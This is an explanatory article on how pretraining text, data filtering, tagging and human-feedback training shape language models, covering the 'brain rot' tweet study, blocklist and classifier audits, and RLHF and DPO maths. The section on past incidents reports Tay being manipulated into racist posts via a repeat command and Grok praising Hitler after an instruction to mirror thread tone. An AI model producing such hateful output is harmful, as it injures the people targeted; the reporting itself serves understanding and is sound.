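In most of the extra reasoning mistakes, the model answered without reasoning first. When GPT-4o-mini classified the wrong answers from the Llama model trained on engagement-defined junk, it put 75% of them in this category. In others, the model had started without a plan or skipped steps it had announced. Factual errors accounted for only 12%.

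Frequency matching may be part of the reason. Every junk post ended within 30 tokens, so the model trained on millions of tokens of posts too short to lay out a problem, work through it and reach a conclusion. A model that had shifted towards writing like viral tweets would tend to answer at once, even if it still had the knowledge to answer correctly. Xing and colleagues also point to the short, attention-seeking posts, but they think the damage goes deeper than the format of the answers.

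### Was it the junk?

Post length could also explain the result, since the engagement definition compared tweets of under 30 tokens with tweets of over 100. Xing and colleagues tested this by selecting posts on one property at a time. Short posts lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 10.0 points compared with long ones, and popular posts lowered it by 16.6 points compared with posts that nobody had liked or shared. On RULER, short posts lowered the score by 16.9 points and popular posts by 13.7. On AdvBench, short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 and popular posts by only 6.4. Length therefore explains much of the result, especially the loss of safety, but it doesn't explain why popular posts harmed reasoning.

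The version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted anonymously to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 reports a correlation of only 0.08 between a post's popularity and its length, so popularity was not a proxy for length. Length correlated more strongly with the supposedly semantic label (0.46), which is unsurprising because extreme brevity was one of the criteria for calling a post junk.

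How popular posts affect a model remains unclear. Xing and colleagues found that the junk posts, defined by engagement, had about the same variety of words as the control posts and fewer duplicates, so neither repetition nor a thin vocabulary is likely to be the cause. The junk posts were angrier and more negative, but their average toxicity score was only 0.052, against 0.031 for the control posts. A difference that small seems unlikely to account for worse answers to science questions. The researchers list such features as possible causes but have not tested them one at a time.

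The revised paper adds two comparisons that make the main result look less dramatic. The researchers repeated the training once with a random sample of tweets and once with C4, the cleaned web corpus.

| Llama 3 8B after training on | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
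| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

Training on C4 lowered reasoning scores by almost 11 points, as much as random tweets did. So ordinary web pages would probably have caused about half of the 20-point gap between the junk-trained model and the original. Continual pretraining pulls an assistant back towards merely continuing text, and any text seems to do this to some extent. But random tweets did much more harm than C4 on RULER and AdvBench, so a developer who updated a finished chatbot with unfiltered tweets would have reason to worry, even if few of them had gone viral.

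Llama 3 8B also declined the most. On ARC-Challenge, the three Qwen models lost between 4 and 7 points as the share of engagement-defined junk rose from 0 to 100%. Qwen3 4B, the newest of them, lost less than one point on RULER. Size alone may not protect a model. When the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on pure junk, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning fell about 5 points from its original level, compared with about 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. They did not train the larger model on control tweets, so some of its loss may be due to further training in general.

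The study measured the models' "dark traits" with a multiple-choice personality test and found a dramatic change in essentially one model, Llama. Its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before the tweets to 75.7 after pure junk, but it was already 39.7 after the control tweets, and it dropped to 29.4 with half junk before rising again. Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1 after pure junk and 0.3 after none. Press reports emphasised the dark traits, and Fortune (2025), for example, reported that brain rot brought out a model's darkest traits.

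Similar caution applies to the safety scores. In the table for Llama, risk mostly rises with the share of engagement-defined junk, with a jump somewhere between 20% and 50%. The study's project page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, still shows the earlier results, in which AdvBench risk went 77.6, 91.6, 80.2, 88.6, 88.8. Changing which tweets counted as control turned this uneven pattern into a nearly steady rise, which suggests that the individual scores are noisy. Qwen2.5 7B scored 43.2 with no junk, 61.0 at 80% and 44.4 at 100%. Under the semantic definition, training on the high-quality tweets alone raised Llama's risk from 61.4 to 83.8, so a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any junk.

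The paper's main statistic is a standardised difference averaged over only four models. Fortune noted at the time that the study had not been peer reviewed, and the revised paper names no journal or conference that has accepted it. No other group seems to have published a replication.

The study's design also limits what it can show about pretraining. The researchers trained finished assistants on tweets, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes tweets with far more text of other kinds and is followed by a long post-training. They say they did not try to imitate training from scratch. Experiments that included 4chan posts in the pretraining mix come closer to that. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, also made a large difference. Pure junk lowered the RULER score from 89.7 to 71.0 at the usual rate, but only from 91.9 to 87.6 at a tenth of that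 rate.

### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues also tried to undo the damage, first without further training. They gave the junk-trained Llama a critique of its answer and had it write a new one. When the model wrote its own critiques, it reasoned at greater length but made more mistakes overall. With critiques from GPT-4o-mini, the model skipped about as much reasoning after six rounds as the original model did. This shows that the model could still use good guidance, but GPT-4o-mini also corrected its logic and facts, so some of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini's own ability.

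They then tried to repair the damaged model by training it on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, or on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control tweets, followed by fine-tuning. Alpaca helped most, but the best repaired models were still 17.3 points behind the original on ARC-Challenge, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench. Training recovered about 14 of the 23 points lost on RULER in the main results, but only 3 of the 20 lost in reasoning.

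Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, but their tests don't support so strong a claim. Alpaca's answers are mostly short, so training on more of them is unlikely to teach a model to reason at length again. The amount of repair training was also small compared with what the model had received before. Meta says it used more than 10 million human-annotated examples in the post-training of Llama 3, while none of the attempted repairs included human feedback or reinforcement learning. Matching the original model is also a demanding standard, since even training on C4 instead of junk would have left the model well short of it.

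*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) studies a different kind of damage and shows why the choice of repair matters. It trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the model's own correct solutions to competition mathematics. One copy trained on a few hundred solutions about eight times each, and another trained once on a much larger set. Both then solved about 95% of new problems. After a round of ordinary instruction tuning, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, and harsher later training took it to 59.3% or below. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, as did brief training on the format of reasoning with almost no mathematics, which suggests that the model had kept the underlying ability.

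Sheikh's model had lost its reasoning through repetition and later training, so the result may not carry over to damage from tweets. But the junk-trained Llama failed mainly by leaving out its reasoning, and training on worked reasoning might repair that kind of fault quickly. Xing and colleagues used general-purpose text to avoid coaching the model for the tests, so they did not try the most promising repair. Their results show that some of the damage remains after some low-effort repairs.

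### When the fault came from somewhere else

News reports often blame a chatbot's training text for an output that had a more immediate cause. Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted by social media. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. Tay predated today's large language models. Microsoft built it from public data and material by staff, including improvisational comedians, and advertised that it would learn from conversation.

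Two days later Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that a group of users had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability the company had overlooked. He did not say what the vulnerability was. Journalists found that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed, which explains some of the worst posts without any learning. Tay also gave offensive replies without that command, and Microsoft never published enough to show whether it had learned them from users that day or assembled them from older data.

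In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix glue into the sauce. Readers traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that AI Overviews draws on search results as it answers, not only on what the model learned in training, and that it had featured "sarcastic or troll-y" posts from forums. Many people had instead connected the advice with Google's recent deal to license Reddit's posts. Google then limited its use of forum posts where they might give misleading advice.

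If Reid's account is right, removing the joke from the pretraining text would not have helped, because the search engine would still have found it. Training may have contributed indirectly, since a better model would have recognised the joke.

Grok's posts of 8 July 2025 are harder to assign to one cause. Replying to users on X, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its maker, xAI, apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the code that prepares Grok's instructions, not the language model itself. The change, which was live for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said Grok repeated and reinforced extremist views in threads that contained them.

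This account fits the behaviour expected of a model that matches frequencies in context. A hateful thread makes hateful continuations more likely, and an instruction to copy the thread's tone makes them even more likely. The account is also convenient for xAI, because replacing an instruction costs much less than retraining a model, and outsiders could not rerun the episode to check it. Grok must have been able to write such posts before the change, and it probably learned to do so from its training text. But any large web crawl contains such material, so the posts are not evidence of how much of that text came from X.

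## Filtering, rewriting and labelling text before training

The pretraining loss pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text, so developers who want fewer faults can change that text before training begins. They can delete, rewrite or label bad documents. All three methods require finding the bad text among billions of pages, and mistakes in finding it affect what the model learns.

### Word blocklists

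The simplest filter deletes a document if it contains any word from a forbidden list. Google used this rule for C4, with a list originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built the same way but without the list.

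The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but it cut the number of tokens from 198 billion to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The deleted documents were therefore longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens against about 430 for those that remained. The rule deletes any document that contains even one listed word, and a longer document is more likely to contain one.

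Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read a sample of 50 that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was offensive or sexual, so the list caught much of what Google wanted to remove, but it also caught a good deal that Google had no reason to remove.

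The losses also differed by dialect. The blocklist deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. These labels are rough because they come from a model trained on tweets. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus. It would have been rare even without the blocklist, at about 0.11%.

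Blocklists also miss hateful text that uses no listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using them to build web corpora.

### Toxicity classifiers and the base rate

A developer can filter training text with a toxicity classifier by deleting every document that scores above a threshold. One such classifier, Perspective API, was trained on comments that people had rated, so human judgement can shape a model before pretraining starts. These raters judged other people's comments rather than a model's outputs.

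Even a fairly accurate classifier deletes a lot of harmless text when toxic text is rare. Suppose 2% of a million web pages are toxic, which is close to the lowest rate in the 2025 audit of web corpora. A classifier that flags 80% of the toxic pages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would delete 16,000 toxic pages and 49,000 harmless ones.

| | Toxic pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
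| Deleted | 16,000 | 49,000 |
| Kept | 4,000 | 931,000 |

The filter does its job, in that toxic pages fall from 2% of the corpus to 0.4%. But three quarters of the pages it deletes are harmless. The share of deleted pages that really are toxic is the filter's precision:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of pages that are toxic, r is the share of toxic pages that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless pages that it flags. In the example, precision is 25%. If half the pages were toxic, as in many test sets, the same classifier would have a precision of 94%. A published precision figure can therefore greatly overstate how many of the web pages a filter deletes are toxic.

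Raising the classifier's threshold makes the filter delete fewer harmless pages but miss more toxic ones. If the classifier flagged 1% of 980,000 harmless pages and half of 20,000 toxic ones, the filter would delete 9,800 harmless pages and leave 10,000 toxic pages in the corpus.

An error rate of 5% is plausible. When Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective API on their 491 hand-labelled pages, its precision was 80%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one in 15 of the non-toxic pages. Those pages were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary pages should be lower. The researchers also trained their own filter, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels for about 250,000 pages. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it.

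Language models that score text for safety sometimes make mistakes that are harder to explain. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had several models score text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). One model gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, and its stated reasons were self-harm and radiation exposure. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, with illegal activity as the reason. The researchers chose a more accurate pair of classifiers and used the higher of the two scores, but this still gave some safe pages too high a score.

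Losing 5% of the harmless pages hardly matters to a developer with more text than it can use, unless the loss falls unevenly, as the C4 audit showed it can with blocklists. Toxicity classifiers are biased against African American English and mentions of minorities partly because of their training data. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. A classifier trained on such data can lower its error by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Maarten Sap and colleagues traced part of the bias against African American English to the raters. In their 2019 experiment, people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was probably in that dialect.

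### What toxicity filtering does to a model

To test the effects of filtering, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books, code and papers. Their copy of C4 had not been filtered with the blocklist. They measured how readily each model produced toxic text, and also fine-tuned and tested it on detecting toxic text and answering questions. The table gives the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

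| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any blocklisted word | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

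The strictest filter halved toxic generation, but it also lowered performance by 5% in toxicity detection and by under 3% in question answering. That trade-off seems reasonable for a chatbot but poor for a model meant to moderate comments. Removing the *least* toxic text gave the best detection scores. The researchers apparently trained only one model per setting, so differences of a percent or so may be due to chance. The strictest filter also deleted 39% of the text, and some of the loss in question answering may come from having less text of any kind. Later experiments suggest that keeping some toxic text can also make a model easier to correct afterwards.

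On C4, the blocklist deleted 21% of the text and lowered toxic generation by 26%. The classifier lowered it by nearly the same amount while deleting 14%. On the Pile, the two filters lowered toxic generation about equally relative to the amount of text they deleted.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 24% of C4's text, whereas GPT-4o labelled only about 2% of C4's pages as promoting harm in the later audit. Part of this gap is due to the missing blocklist and to high-scoring documents tending to be long. But most of what the filter deleted was probably harmless by GPT-4o's definition, as expected from the base-rate calculation.

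Developers can also drop a whole source. Removing books from the Pile lowered toxic generation by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. Removing the pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted lowered toxic generation by 5.2% and question-answering performance by 1.4%. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic generation by 4.2%. The Pile's "social" category, mostly subtitles, chat logs, emails and posts from Hacker News, was only 1% of the text, and removing it made almost no difference.

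### Quality classifiers

To build a quality classifier, developers choose documents they consider well written and train a small model to tell them from random web pages. They then keep the pages that most resemble the chosen documents, so the choice of documents determines what counts as quality. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText for GPT-3; Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites for PaLM; and Meta used pages cited in Wikipedia for its first LLaMA.

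DataComp-LM, a 2024 project led by Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues, compared ways of cleaning the same web crawl. In one, the researchers trained a fast word-based classifier to distinguish examples of good text from random pages, then kept the tenth of the crawl that scored highest. The examples were high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. Models trained on the result did better on standard tests than models trained on pages chosen for their likeness to Wikipedia or books.

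This kind of filter favours pages that resemble what Reddit's voters liked, even when the pages have nothing to do with Reddit. It also favours pages that resemble the writing of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on raters' judgements. Those raters therefore have some indirect influence over which web pages a later base model is trained on, before anyone has judged the new model's outputs.

Quality filtering helps, but unevenly. Longpre and colleagues tested the classifier that Google had used for PaLM. The mildest setting kept 91% of C4 and raised question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, while the strictest kept 46% and raised them by only 0.7%. Scores on biomedical and academic questions rose most with the mild filter, even though the classifier tends to rate technical text poorly. Scores on questions about books fell.

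Quality filtering also *increased* toxic generation. Books partly explain this, because the classifier rates them highly and they are the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile. They can't fully explain it, since removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic generation.

"Quality" in this sense is mostly a matter of style. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built an imitation of GPT-3's filter and ran it on American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not indicate whether a news source was factually reliable.

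### Rewriting toxic passages

Deleting a page also deletes any useful facts on it, so some researchers have tried rewriting instead. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, built a pipeline called HSPD that turns a toxic passage into a milder one with much the same meaning. A language model receives the passage with an instruction to rewrite it. As it writes, a smaller model that the researchers have trained on hate speech also predicts each next token. HSPD lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most strongly relative to the rewriting model, and it intervenes more when the two models' predictions differ more. It then generates several versions and keeps the one with the highest score:

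score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ)(similarity to the original)

In the main experiment λ was 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight.

The researchers rewrote a dataset of hate speech and trained four existing models further on the result. They then had the models continue statements about social groups, 25 times per statement. The probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL and from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama 2 7B. (The abstract gives a starting figure of 0.42 for GPT2-XL, but that is the score of the best earlier methods.) When the rewriting model worked from the instruction alone, GPT2-XL's figure was still 0.48, so most of the reduction came from using the hate-speech model. With a larger rewriting model, however, using the hate-speech model reduced toxicity very little further.

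The models' writing got worse. The variety of word pairs in GPT2-XL's continuations fell by about half, and Llama's continuations became considerably less fluent, as measured by another model. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1 to 4 points. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can also remove sarcasm and emotional force.

It is too early to say whether HSPD would work on a pretraining corpus. Nobody pretrained a model on the rewritten text, and the passages averaged only about 35 words. The researchers used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to judge the models, which favours their method. They also did not compare it with further training on ordinary clean text, which had halved GPT-2's figure for non-toxic prompts in the 2020 experiments. A more basic problem is that a polite version of a hateful claim may still make the claim, and HSPD rewards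 rewrites for staying close to the original.

Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite web pages as lessons, podcasts and conversations that added context rather than merely softening the language. This produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Early versions of the instructions sanitised the text so much that important details disappeared. For pages rated at the two most dangerous levels, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

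### Keeping bad text and tagging it

A model can also learn from bad text without imitating it, if the text is labelled. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence in their corpus with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained a model as usual, and it learned what tends to follow each marker. When generating text, they began every output with the "good" marker.

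The researchers tested the markers on a model of 124 million parameters, tiny even then, trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The average toxicity score of its outputs was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Deleting toxic documents gave a worse trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. The researchers estimated general ability from how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's.

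The classifier's mistakes also affect tagging, but in a different way. In the earlier example, the 4,000 toxic pages that the classifier missed would carry the "good" marker. The 49,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged would stay in the corpus, so the model could still learn facts from them. But it would also learn to avoid writing like them, which is a problem if many are in African American English. Anyone able to start an output with the "bad" marker can also prompt the model for the kind of text that the developer wanted to avoid.

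Maini and colleagues tagged only the unsafe text, inserting a warning token at random positions amounting to 5% of a passage's length. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure tracks several possible continuations. At each step, it discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token, then picks the most probable of the rest.

The researchers combined this with their other methods in models of 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they gave each model ordinary instruction and safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models then fulfilled.

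| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on unsafe text | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model *more* willing to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to unsafe text if its training data contains none. That is plausible, but the filter in this test was extreme. A page scored 1 for a mild swearword such as "damn" and could score 2 for a passing mention of politics or religion. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deleting only the worst pages, and a five-point difference between two small models is not strong evidence.

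The larger improvements came from adding text that shows how to handle harmful subjects, and from tagging. These changes did not lower the average score on standard tests (42.8% for unfiltered text, 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons). When the researchers used tags only during instruction tuning, the model still fulfilled about 30% of the harmful requests. They take this as proof that tags must be introduced early. But that model seems to have had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten text and refusals, so the timing of the tags may not fully explain this result.

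### What developers do now

Developers of recent corpora seem to put more work into raising quality than into removing toxic text. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute removed duplicates, used classifiers to sort pages by topic and quality, and repeated the best pages several times instead of applying a single quality cut-off. Rewriting has also become common, though usually for different reasons from Shao's. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus includes low-quality pages rephrased by a language model, and Moonshot AI rephrased part of the text for Kimi K2 in 2025. They did this because good text is scarce and a new wording lets a model learn more from the same facts.

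Safety filters increasingly target dangerous knowledge. OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining text of its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, for harmful content, especially hazardous biological information. The same month, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model's accuracy above chance on questions about such weapons fell by a third, without a clear loss elsewhere. Filtering may work better for this purpose than for toxicity, because a model can easily form an insult from ordinary words but is unlikely to work out a weapons protocol that was missing from its training text. Some researchers also filter, or add to, the training text about AI itself.

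Google tagged a small share of PaLM 2's pretraining text for toxicity in 2023, but the leading companies haven't disclosed whether they still use tags. Google's model cards for Gemini list deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering but don't give thresholds or the amounts removed.

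## How judgements of a model's outputs become training

Filters, rewrites and tags change the text a model learns from, whereas human feedback concerns the answers the model gives afterwards. Developers collect this feedback in rounds. In each round, they sample answers from the current model, have raters compare them, and fit a reward model to the raters' judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and use the changed model for the next round.

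### Collecting comparisons

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in the year before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and screened them for how well they recognised harmful or sensitive text. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a rater can supply many comparisons after reading one prompt.

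OpenAI gave the contractors written guidelines to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but in the final evaluations it asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This difference matters for the toxicity results below.

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though they told them that lying isn't helpful. At each turn of a chat with the model, a crowdworker chose between two possible replies, marked how strongly they preferred their choice, and continued the conversation from it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted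 the rest equally, so a mild preference influenced training as much as a strong one.

Developers now often buy comparisons from specialist companies. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The developer expects to discard much of the early data while the two sides work out the instructions. Outsiders rarely see those instructions. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT and later deleted them. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that he recovered a copy.

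### From comparisons to scores

A list of verdicts covers only the answers that raters saw. To judge new answers, developers train a reward model, usually by taking a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They train it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

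P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual verdict:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

A verdict for A gives the reward model a loss of −log 0.73, or about 0.31. A verdict for B gives a loss of about 1.31 and moves the two scores 2.7 times as far, because the adjustment is proportional to the probability the reward model had assigned to the other verdict. If the two scores could move freely and 73% of verdicts went to A, A's score would settle about 1 above B's.

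Only differences between scores affect the loss. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same verdicts as 1.2 and 0.2, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is good in any absolute sense. To give the scores a fixed reference point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The scores also combine everything a rater cared about into one number. An answer may score higher because it is accurate, polite or nicely formatted, and the number doesn't show which. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted its own raters' judgements about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two raters agreed with each other.

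Web users sometimes contribute to reward models too. Kirk and colleagues describe projects, including Anthropic's, that trained the reward model first on ratings from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, then on crowdworkers' comparisons. The scores used to train the assistant may therefore reflect some forum votes, even if every rater on the project was a paid contractor.

### Training against the scores

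The language model answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. The reward model can score any number of new answers, so this part of the round needs no raters. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes answers more likely if they scored better than expected and less likely if they didn't. These early projects usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model.

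The aim is to maximise

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π stands for the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of the model it started as, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the first set has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those that the reward model has learned to judge.

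This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀ × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this formula, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

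### What happens to an insult

Take a model that answers some message with an insult 2% of the time and with a civil reply 98% of the time, as it might after learning from a forum with those frequencies. Suppose that the reward model gives the insult −1 and the civil reply +1, and that β is 0.5. The calculation is

insult: 0.02 × e^−2 ≈ 0.0027

civil reply: 0.98 × e^2 ≈ 7.24

Dividing each by their sum gives the insult a probability of about 0.04%. The number of insults in a million answers falls from 20,000 with the starting model to about 370. The chance of seeing at least one insult in 25 answers falls from 40% to below 1%.

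A simpler method gives nearly the same result. If the starting model wrote two replies and a filter always kept the better one, the user would see an insult only when both replies were insults, which would also happen 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). With either method, the civil replies come from the starting model, and feedback only changes how often the user gets one.

The insult does not disappear, because removing the last few insults would increase the penalty more than the reward. With β at 0.5, the objective is 0.96 for the starting model, which has no penalty because it hasn't changed. It is 0.9901 for the model with 0.04% insults and 0.9899 for a model with none. The last two values are very close, and real training would not find the optimum so precisely, but the formula never gives zero probability to an answer that started above zero.

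The result depends heavily on β:

| β | The odds of an insult fall by a factor of | Final probability of an insult |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.75% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 0.0001% |

Feedback thus reweights what pretraining and supervised fine-tuning supplied. The pretraining loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its text, but feedback can make a model give a reply more often than raters would choose it. With a reward gap of 2, raters would choose the civil reply 88% of the time, yet the model ends up giving it 99.96% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues use the example of a misconception that half of all people believe to explain why developers want this. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

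Reweighting can also make a rare good answer common. Suppose the model writes an unusually good reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it +3. Its share rises to only about 0.5% with β at 0.5, but to about 69% with β at 0.2. An answer that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability, however high its reward. In practice, a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so the obstacle is that training cannot reward an answer that never appears in the samples.

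Context still matters after training. In the earlier forum example, insults made up 1% of replies in calm threads and 21% in quarrels. With the same rewards and β at 0.5, training lowers those rates to about 0.02% and 0.5%, but an insult is still over 20 times as likely in a quarrel as in a calm thread.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop well before that. Bai and colleagues set the weight of their penalty at only 0.001 and suspected that they didn't need it. At that weight, a fully optimized model would give almost only the highest-scoring answers. Their models stayed closer to the starting model mainly because training was short. They also wondered whether feedback teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on part of what it could already do, though they said the question may be ill-defined. For much of training, the reward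 rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. They thought training might be changing the model in much the same way as picking the best of several samples from the starting model, which is consistent with the reweighting account but doesn't prove it.

If two answers get the same reward, training doesn't change their relative frequency. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets express nearly the same positions, and that training on them changed a model's positions less than supervised fine-tuning had. Still, after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, the share of neutral answers on climate change fell by 0.10 to 0.24, depending on the algorithm. Training on pairs that the researchers built to differ in position had a clearer effect.

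### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to remove a step. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

reward = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. The probability that raters prefer A to B becomes

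σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until this expression predicts the recorded verdicts, using the same loss as reward model training. The insult example shows that the two methods agree. The civil reply went from 98% to 99.96%, which gives 0.5 × log(0.9996/0.98), or about 0.01. The insult went from 2% to 0.037%, which gives about −1.99. The difference is 2, equal to the gap between the original rewards of +1 and −1.

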